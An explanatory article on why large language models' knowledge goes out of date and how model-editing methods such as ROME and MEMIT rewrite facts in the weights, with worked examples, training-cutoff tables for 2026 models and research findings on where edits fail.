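# Outdated knowledge in large language models and model editing

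## Why a model's knowledge goes out of date

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Anything it can state about the world without looking it up comes from the text its developer trained it on, which ends at some date. When a government falls or two companies merge after that date, the model keeps giving the old answer, as fluently as it would give a correct one. Model editing changes what a model says about a chosen fact without retraining it, usually by altering a few of the numbers inside it. The main alternatives are to give the model up-to-date documents when somebody asks a question, or to train it further on newer text.

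### How a fact gets into the weights

In the invented town of Eastmere, Ruiz has been mayor for many years, and newspapers, council minutes and an encyclopedia page all mention this. Then the town elects Okafor as its new mayor.

A model that learned about Eastmere before the election did so through changes to its weights (or parameters), the numbers inside it that training sets. During training, the model receives the opening of a sentence, such as "The mayor of Eastmere is", and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that token was "Ruiz" and the model gave it 2%, the penalty is about 3.9; at 90%, it is about 0.1. For each weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would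 have reduced the penalty, shifts the weight a tiny amount in that direction, and moves on to the next piece of text. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of unsolved problems in the field, reports that Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, was trained on two trillion tokens.

After training on enough sentences about Ruiz, the model gives "Ruiz" a high probability whenever the text calls for Eastmere's mayor. The fact is a tendency of many weights acting together, not an entry in a table, and the same weights help to produce the names of other towns' mayors and much other text. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT are based on the idea that a fact is still concentrated enough to find and rewrite.

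After training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the computer only reads them when people use the model. If a user types that Okafor won the election, the model will usually answer accordingly, because that sentence is now part of the text it is continuing. When the next user asks in a new conversation, the model will name Ruiz again. Developers could in principle let the weights change with use, but millions of people share the same copy. The weights would no longer be the ones the developer tested, and anyone could try to teach the model falsehoods.

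### Training cutoffs in late 2026

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may lack accurate information about anything after that date.

OpenAI states its cutoffs to the day in *Compare models*, which lists May 18, 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable model, and June 1, 2026 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both came out on November 17. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives only a month, June 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same cutoff for Fable 5.2's predecessor. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a compilation from June,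 shows a much longer gap between cutoff and release for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 18, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 183 days |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | June 1, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 169 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 132 to 161 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 63 to 92 days |
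| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | May 19, 2026 | about 16 months |

Some of the gap is unavoidable because, after the main round of next-word training, developers train the model again to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant, and then test it. A newer version does not always have newer facts. The two Fable models were released ten weeks apart, but their cutoffs fall in the same month. Someone who upgraded in November to ask about a July election got no new information about it from the model's weights.

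The gap also grows after release. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027, and by then the model's newest facts will be at least fourteen months old. Google may have accepted a sixteen-month gap at the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash because the model can use search results when it answers, though that is a guess.

### The effective cutoff

A stated cutoff marks where the training text ends, but usually little of that text comes from the last few months. Most pages about Eastmere predate the election, and the old pages that still name Ruiz stay online, where the next web crawl can collect them. A model with a June cutoff may have trained on a May report of Okafor's victory and still answer "Ruiz", because hundreds of older pages trained it to give that answer.

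In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested language models on successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia pages to find which version's wording each model predicted best. The date of that version is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. It was often earlier than the developer's stated cutoff, and a single model could have different effective cutoffs for different sources of text.

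They traced the mismatch to two causes. New releases of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind many training sets, contain a lot of old text. The software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of one page can remain. This is plausible given how much web text is repeated. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 61-word sequence that occurs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and note that near-duplicates are harder to find than exact ones.

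Outsiders cannot easily check whether the models of 2026 lag in the same way. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix with duplicates removed. The mix also includes text generated by other models, which might be another way for old facts to enter a new model. Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff", and for Claude Fable 5.1 both are June 2026. Either Anthropic covered the last months before the cutoff well, or a month is too coarse a unit to show the difference.

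### The problem as the 2023 survey stated it

Developers can update a model by retraining it on newer data, but this is expensive. In their survey, Kaddour and colleagues estimate that a single training run can take up to hundreds of thousands of compute hours and cost up to millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, a brief extra round of training on chosen examples, costs less. But the model then has to lose the old fact as well as learn the new one, which Kaddour and colleagues call "non-trivial". For example, fifty new sentences about Mayor Okafor have to outweigh everything the model learned about Mayor Ruiz. If the developer trains the model hard enough to achieve this, the changed weights may no longer work for something else.

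The argument that retraining is too expensive to do often is partly out of date. Anthropic's stated cutoffs moved from August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 to January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, and then to June 2026 for Fable 5.1. So a rich laboratory now updates its models' knowledge about every five months, either by training a new model or by training an existing one further. That doesn't help a hospital that needs one dosage guideline corrected today, or someone running a freely downloadable model that its makers no longer update.

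The survey calls the challenge in cases like these "Isolated Model Updates without Side-Effects", which involves two competing requirements. Related information has to change along with the edited fact, so if Okafor is mayor, Okafor also chairs whatever the mayor chairs. Unrelated information has to stay the same, including who is mayor of neighboring Dunford, even though a question about Dunford's mayor looks very much like one about Eastmere's. Kaddour and colleagues judged the editing methods of 2023 to be limited in this respect, citing experiments in which edits had created unintended associations.

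### Two remedies, and the kinds of editing

One of the two remedies in the survey is retrieval augmentation, which finds relevant documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's prompt. The facts are stored in an index, a searchable collection outside the model, so maintainers can replace the index without changing the model's weights. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers replaced an old index with a newer one, and their model could then answer questions about world leaders who had changed in between.

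The other remedy is model editing, and here Kaddour and colleagues divide the methods by whether they change the original weights. Two families do:

- Locate-and-edit methods, among them ROME and MEMIT, first find the part of the model that they take to hold the fact and then compute a change to it.
- Meta-learning methods train a separate network on many sample edits, until that network can take in "the mayor of Eastmere is Okafor" and predict the change to the weights.

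The remaining methods leave the original weights unchanged and either add a second model to handle the edited facts or insert new weights next to the old ones. One design the survey mentions wraps layers of the model in small add-on modules and uses a similarity test to decide when to apply an edit. A question about Eastmere's mayor would pass the test and get the new answer, while a question about tax law would go through the model as before.

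Three years later, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts editing methods in nearly the same way, into locate-then-edit, meta-learning, additional parameters and external memory. The difference is that external memory can be plain text that the system looks up when a question arrives, and Kaddour and colleagues would class much of that as retrieval. When a paper reports that editing does better or worse than retrieval, readers need to check which methods it classes as editing.

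Ren and colleagues give the usual reasons for altering a model's weights even when a lookup would work. Changing the model itself seems more principled, an edited model answers as quickly as the original, and the methods score almost perfectly on some tests. They think these advantages can be misleading, and how well the methods appear to work depends heavily on which tests are used.

### Four measures of an edit

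Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The edit turns (Eastmere, mayor, Ruiz) into (Eastmere, mayor, Okafor). Researchers then evaluate the edit on four measures, each with its own kind of test question.

| Measure | What it checks | Test question | Answer that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (edit success) | The new answer to the prompt used for the edit | "The mayor of Eastmere is" | Okafor |
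| Generalization (generality) | The new answer to rewordings of that prompt | "Who heads the town government in Eastmere?" | Okafor |
| Locality (specificity) | Unchanged answers to unrelated questions | "Who is the mayor of Dunford?" | Whatever the model answered before the edit |
| Portability | The right consequences of the new fact | "Where was the mayor of Eastmere born?" | Okafor's birthplace |

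Ren and colleagues define all four measures as averages. The original model is f₀, and the model after t edits is fₜ. For the first three measures, a prompt scores 1 if the most probable answer from fₜ is the correct new answer, and 0 otherwise. Reliability is the mean score over the edit prompts, generalization is the mean over their rewordings, and portability is the mean over questions about the edits' consequences. Locality is the mean over unrelated prompts, which score 1 if fₜ and f₀ give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. Scoring takes place after all t edits, so a method that updates a mayor's name to Okafor but loses the change while updating the next hundred mayors scores 0 on the Okafor prompt.

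No single measure is enough to judge an edit. A broken model that answered "Okafor" to every question would have perfect reliability and generalization, and only locality and portability would expose the fault. Locality compares the edited model with the original model, not with the truth, so if the original was wrong about Dunford's mayor, an edit passes by preserving the mistake.

Portability is the most demanding of the four, and Ren and colleagues complain that many studies leave it out. Their definition covers aliases, causal relationships and reversed questions such as "Which town has Okafor as its mayor?" A portability test also depends on facts already stored in the model. If the weights contain nothing about Okafor's birthplace, the model fails the question in the table however good the edit was.

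The triple doesn't record when a fact was true, which is a drawback when facts change. After the edit, the model should still answer "Ruiz" when asked "Who was mayor of Eastmere before Okafor?", but an edit that treats the old fact as an error to overwrite could easily lose that answer. The procedure also doesn't require the new fact to be true. The sample edit that Ren and colleagues use to explain the notation changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya.

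All four measures concern facts, so an edited model could pass them all even if editing had made it worse at arithmetic. Ren and colleagues therefore also tested their edited models on mathematical problems.

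## How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact in the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact by altering one weight matrix in a model. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) uses a relaxed version of the same calculation to change thousands of facts at once. Largely the same researchers published both methods in 2022. Both methods rely on the idea that one kind of layer stores facts, taking in a subject and returning what the model has learned about it.

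### The feed-forward layer as a store

These models are transformers, stacks of layers that all have the same design. For every token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a feed-forward layer, which works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix (a grid of weights), sets negative results to zero or close to it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

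Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to certain patterns in the text, and that the matching row of the second matrix is a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to read the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. The students found a recognizable pattern for every key, such as text about TV shows. The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the actual next word in up to 3.5% of cases, though this is far above chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys in a layer, so a single row rarely determines the answer by itself.

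ROME therefore treats the whole vector that enters the second matrix as the key, k, and the whole second matrix, W, as a store that returns the value Wk, rather than looking for a fact in any one row. When the model processes the last token of "Eastmere", k represents the town, and Wk is what this layer adds about it, which might include the name of its mayor. One matrix can hold many such pairs approximately, if training has set its weights so that Wk is close to the right value for each key.

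### Causal tracing

To find out which layers matter for recalling a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a procedure called causal tracing. They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights, already completed correctly. One was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model continues with "Seattle". They ran each prompt in three ways:

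- In the clean run, the model processed the prompt normally, and the researchers saved all its hidden states.
- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually made the model lose the answer.
- In the restoration runs, they kept the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that state matters.

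The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model predicts the next word from that position.

The researchers then restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs, ten neighboring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers add facts about the subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

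These figures are averages, and individual facts can differ. For example, when the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered but "Electric" did not.

### ROME, step by step

To make the model name Okafor as mayor of Eastmere, ROME first computes the key. It runs the model on "Eastmere" preceded by different short random openings, records the vector that enters W at the name's last token each time, and averages these vectors. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the text before the name.

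The key contains nothing about mayors, so the model uses the same key to retrieve the town's population and history. The new value, v, therefore has to include the new mayor without losing the rest. ROME searches for v before changing any weights. It starts from an output vector for the layer and adjusts it in small steps until the model gives "Okafor" a high probability after "The mayor of Eastmere is". The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Eastmere is a", so that the model still treats Eastmere as a town.

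ROME then changes W so that the key k returns v, while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. Let K₀ be the matrix whose columns are the old keys, and V₀ the matrix of their values. The new matrix Ŵ should minimize the total squared error ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² while satisfying Ŵk = v exactly.

This problem has an exact solution. Write C for K₀K₀ᵀ, a matrix that summarizes which directions the old keys tend to point in. If training has already made W the best fit to the old pairs, then WC = V₀K₀ᵀ. The condition on the new fact adds one term, so that ŴC = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the old values altogether and leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Solving for the change, and choosing Λ so that Ŵk = v, gives

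Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Nobody has a full list of the old keys or values, but the old values have dropped out, and a good sample of the keys is enough to estimate C. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 key vectors collected while the model processed Wikipedia articles. The change to W is a single column multiplied by a single row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name.

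To see what the formula does, suppose that keys and values have two numbers each and that W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A layer would have this C if its old keys were (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, so the first direction is the common one. The new fact has k = (1, 1) and v = (3, 1).

1. The current output Wk is (1, 1), so the error to correct is v − Wk = (2, 0).
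2. C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), because dividing by C shrinks the common direction.
3. kᵀC⁻¹k is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
4. The change is therefore (2, 0) times the row (0.25, 1), divided by 1.25, which is [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]].

The new matrix, [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]], maps (1, 1) to exactly (3, 1), but it also changes the outputs for the old keys. The output for the common key (1, 0) becomes (1.4, 0), a shift of 0.4, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) becomes (1.6, 1), a shift of 1.6. Without C, the formula would weight all directions equally, and both outputs would shift by 1. Since four of the five old keys are the common one, using C lowers the total squared shift from 5 to 3.2.

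ROME can't remove the side effects of an edit, but it pushes them toward directions that few old keys use. The key for neighboring Dunford probably resembles Eastmere's, so the edit may also shift Dunford's output somewhat toward "Okafor".

### MEMIT, step by step

ROME handles one fact at a time, and each new edit shifts the outputs for the facts edited before it. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, instead put all the new facts into one joint calculation, which is batch editing. They also dropped the requirement that each new fact come out exactly right. MEMIT minimizes the squared error on the old pairs plus the squared error on the new ones. The solution is the change

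RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the new keys and the columns of R are the errors v − Wk for each new fact. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods: ROME imposes the new fact as an equation, and MEMIT treats it as one more term in a least-squares fit.

With the numbers from the ROME example, the MEMIT change is about [[0.22, 0.89], [0, 0]]. The first number of the output rises from 1 to about 2.11, short of the target of 3. But the outputs for the old keys shift by only 0.22 and 0.89, and the total squared shift falls from 3.2 to about 1.

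The user multiplies C by a constant to set how much the old facts count. If C were ten times larger in the example, the first output would reach only about 1.22. On GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion weights, Meng and colleagues found that a larger constant improved locality but reduced reliability and generalization.

A user could also give the new facts more weight. In the example, counting the new fact a hundred times brings the output to 2.98. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this formula approaches ROME as the weight on the new facts goes to infinity, and approaches AlphaEdit, a more recent method, as the weight on the old facts goes to infinity.

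MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), so that no single layer has to change much. It first computes the hidden state after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current state and that target, runs the model again to measure what remains, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, and continues until layer 8 has to supply all the rest. Later layers can therefore partly make up for any shortfall from earlier ones.

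### What the original experiments found

The ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". False statements make a good test because the model can't already have learned them. On CounterFact, an edit passes on reliability and generalization if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. Locality is tested on similar subjects with the same true answer. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, for example, the model should still give Paris a higher probability than Rome as the location of the Louvre. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low.

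| Model and edit | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, one fact | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, ROME, one fact | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME, 10,000 facts in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 facts at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), MEMIT, 10,000 facts at once | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 |

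For single edits, the best competing method scored 66.9 on GPT-2 XL and 68.7 on GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer made GPT-J give the new answer every time, but also made it wrong about nearly 90% of the similar subjects. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts from edited models found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent, a drawback the table doesn't show.

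ROME's scores stayed high for about 10 edits in a row but were falling by the 32nd. MEMIT's scores were still high after 10,000 edits, though its generalization score was then about ten points lower than ROME's after a single edit. The 10,000 edits took about seven and a half hours on GPT-J.

MEMIT also did well on a stricter test, zsRE, which uses true facts and requires the new answer to be the model's most probable one. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edit prompts and 89.7% of the rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. But those questions were chosen at random, so they may miss damage to closely related subjects, where Meng and colleagues had already warned it is most likely to appear.

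An appendix to the MEMIT paper describes the test closest to the problem of outdated knowledge. The researchers had the results for 435 House seats, 35 Senate seats and 36 governorships within a week of the US elections of November 8, 2022, and wrote them into GPT-J. The edit scored 100% for reliability and 94% for generalization on the measures used in the CounterFact tests, but the researchers gave no locality score.

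Both papers acknowledge that the edits work in only one direction. An edit to "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" doesn't change how the model completes "The CEO of Apple is", which needs a separate edit. The models in both papers were also small by 2026 standards, but the approach also works on somewhat newer ones. Liu and colleagues report that batch editing still works for 10,000 facts on LLaMA-3-8B, although making the same number of edits one after another ruins the model.

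### Does tracing show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best in the layer where causal tracing finds the strongest effect, as they should if tracing finds where a model stores a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. For many of these facts, the strongest effect was outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, but ROME still changed them. At layer 6, ROME's default in these experiments, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

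The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing may have added so little partly because ROME almost always succeeded. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% may largely reflect the last layer's poor score. But the researchers got the same result when they scored edits on rewordings and on similar subjects. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts instead of replacing them, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

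To explain this, they suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so a large enough change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This fits the ROME paper's own conjecture that any middle feed-forward layer could hold any given fact.

More recent work mostly supports the objection. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, gives an example in which tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared ways of choosing the layer, using a variant of ROME on GPT-2 XL and a set of biographical facts. Edits at the layer chosen by tracing scored 0.689 for reliability. Using the best single layer for the whole set scored 0.826, and choosing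 the best layer for each fact raised the score only a little further, to 0.890. A good layer for one set of facts also usually worked well for others, so an engineer can find one by trying sample edits.

Tracing still indicates roughly which layers to edit. In the MEMIT paper, edits to late layers, where tracing had found little effect, did considerably worse. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, tracing identified the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. The best layers to edit overlapped with these layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by measuring edit success.

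*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) also describes edits found by trial, but for a different purpose. A 27-billion-weight model edited its own weights to fix reasoning that ran on until it hit the length limit, and its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new math problems by 6.6 percentage points. The edit added no facts, so it doesn't show whether a model could update its own knowledge this way.

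If Hase and colleagues are right, ROME and MEMIT can still edit facts, because their formulas need a layer where a new value can steer the answer, whether or not the old fact was stored there. But Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case in which the best possible edits at random locations changed a model's behavior as effectively as retraining the whole model, so a successful edit is little or no evidence of where a model stores a fact. An edit can therefore make the model answer "Okafor" while other layers still contribute "Ruiz", and a question that the edit doesn't reach could still produce the old mayor's name.

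## What edits break and where they fail to carry over

An edited model can name Okafor as mayor of Eastmere and still get related questions wrong. It may start naming Okafor as mayor of other towns, or still give Ruiz's birthplace when asked where the mayor was born. Researchers had documented both errors by the end of 2023. Later work found that the standard tests made edits look far more successful than they were, and that many methods ruin a model after enough edits.

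### What single edits miss

In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (2023), Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues made the usual locality test a little harder by putting the edited fact before a question about something else. In the mayor example, the prompt would be "The mayor of Eastmere is Okafor. The mayor of Dunford is". Edited models that had passed the usual test often gave the new name for the unrelated subject too, because the edit had made "Okafor" more likely after any mention of Eastmere.

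The same year, Yao, Wang and colleagues compared the available methods in *Editing Large Language Models* and found that methods with high reliability often did poorly on questions that used the new fact in another form. Two sets of test questions then measured whether models also picked up the consequences of an edit. RippleEdits, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues, tests facts that should change along with the edited one, such as the name of the mayor's sister. MQuAKE, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, has questions that require chains of two to four facts. To answer "In which country was the mayor of Eastmere born?", a model has to recall the new mayor, then Okafor's birthplace, then the country it is in. On both sets, edited models could usually state the new fact but missed many of its consequences.

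The way ROME and MEMIT work explains some of this. Their edits act when the model reads "Eastmere", so they can't help with "Which town has Okafor as its mayor?", which doesn't contain that word. A chain question does contain it, but by the time the model has retrieved "Okafor", it may have already passed the layers where it would look up Okafor's birthplace.

Edits are less robust to rewording when several of them concern the same subject. If Eastmere elects Okafor and also moves its town hall, both edits have nearly the same key, so a single value has to supply both facts. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models edited in this way could complete the sentences used for the edits but failed when a user phrased the same request as a question or an instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the value for a single fact could shift by about 93 units before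 the model lost the answer. A value shared by several facts could shift by only about 23, less than the shift of about 26 caused by rewording the prompt.

They trace part of the shift to C, the matrix that steers an edit's side effects toward directions few old keys use. Small differences between keys in those directions therefore change the edit's effect a lot. In the two-number ROME example, adding 0.1 to the second number of the key changes the edit's contribution by 0.16, compared with 0.1 without C. Leaving C out of the real calculation cut the shift from 26 to about 17. Liu, Si and colleagues argue that leaving C out is safe because keys for different subjects have little in common, but they measured average similarity, which could hide close pairs such as Eastmere and Dunford.

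### Why the test scores were too high

Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake usually leads to more. Many editing tests prevented this with teacher forcing, which replaces each token the model chooses with the correct one before the model predicts the next one. This is normal in training, but in a test it shows the model much of the correct answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *The Mirage of Model Editing* with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The model starts with "Beyoncé", the program replaces this with "BC", and the model continues with "Jean". It gets three of the five words right and scores 60%. Without the corrections, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores zero.

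QAEdit is a new dataset, built from three widely used collections of questions to measure how much editing results depend on whether the test is realistic. Six editing methods were tested on it in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, with one edit made at a time. Their average reliability was 95.6% under the usual test and 38.9% under a realistic one.

The two tests differ in four ways, so teacher forcing doesn't account for the whole gap. Yang and colleagues also changed the conditions one at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each column in the table below adds one change to the test and keeps the earlier ones. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE store edits in added components.

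| Method | Usual test | Instructions added to the prompt | No teacher forcing | Whole answer judged right or wrong | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most serious flaw in the usual test of edited models. For ROME, though, removing it lowered the score by 8 points, while letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by 23. The test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever the model would have written next. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the correct "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

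Some of the lost points reflect bad writing more than missing knowledge. Another edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then repeated his name over and over. The realistic test also uses a second language model as judge. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that such judges become biased when they grade hundreds of tokens against a correct answer of fewer than five. The true success rate of a single ROME edit on these questions may therefore be somewhat above 55.6%, but it is well below 98.5%.

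### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, checked whether edited models respond to a question's meaning or just to the name in it. They tested nine locate-and-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then prompted the edited model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Given the edit, the only language that would be wrong here is English.

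After MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary CounterFact prompts and also to 69.4% of negated ones. On zsRE, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. After edits of the form "X is not Y", the model completed "X is" with Y for 81.5% of the CounterFact facts. So an edit stating that Okafor is not the mayor of Eastmere would probably make the model name Okafor as mayor.

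This is less surprising given where the edit acts. The model processes text from left to right, so when it processes "Eastmere" in "The mayor of Eastmere is not", it hasn't yet processed "not". The key is therefore the same with or without the negation, and the edit adds the same value. Only later parts of the model can take "not" into account, and the edit doesn't help them do so.

In the true-or-false test, the researchers asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but accepted only 37.3% of the same facts as true. Accuracy on this test was lower than edit success in 32 of the 36 combinations of method and dataset.

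Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that edits exploit shortcuts, much as small, meaningless changes to an image can fool an image classifier. They also write that every method collapsed on every dataset under negation, but in their figures for WikiCounterfact, Llama-3 gave the edited answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, depending on the method. Language models generally handle negation poorly, so editing may not have caused all the errors on the other datasets. The true-or-false results are stronger evidence of shortcuts, because a model that had learned the new fact should accept it as true.

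### Making the model choose

Gu and colleagues tested three recent editing methods, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using 1,000 zsRE facts. They gave the model multiple-choice questions that included both the old and new answers and told it to choose from its own memory. In one version, it could also answer "uncertain". They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it.

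| Method | New answer, teacher forcing | New answer, no teacher forcing | Chose the new answer | Chose it after two further rounds of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 | n/a |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 | 34.2 |

With teacher forcing, even the unedited model scored 45.7%. RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model write the new answer far more often but hardly changed which answer it chose. This surface compliance isn't inevitable, since AlphaEdit's edits mostly held, but AlphaEdit also disturbed unrelated answers the most.

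Text in the prompt also easily overrode edited facts. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time. A model should generally follow the documents in its prompt, and the unedited model's rate also fell, from 33.7% to 14.0%. Still, an old news article about Mayor Ruiz could undo the edit for that conversation.

The last column shows the effect of editing the same facts repeatedly, as would be necessary after each new election in Eastmere. The first round of edits introduced the new answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored them. With every editing method, the model chose the new answers less often after the third round than after the first.

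### Collapse after many edits

ROME and MEMIT protect the original model's keys but not earlier edits, so a new edit can overwrite an old one. Each edit also adds a small error to everything else the layer does, so later layers receive inputs less and less like those they were trained on. Eventually the model loses abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another on each of three models. With ROME and MEMIT, reliability under the realistic test was at most 0.2%, and locality was close to zero. Fine-tuning with FT-M averaged 40.5% reliability.

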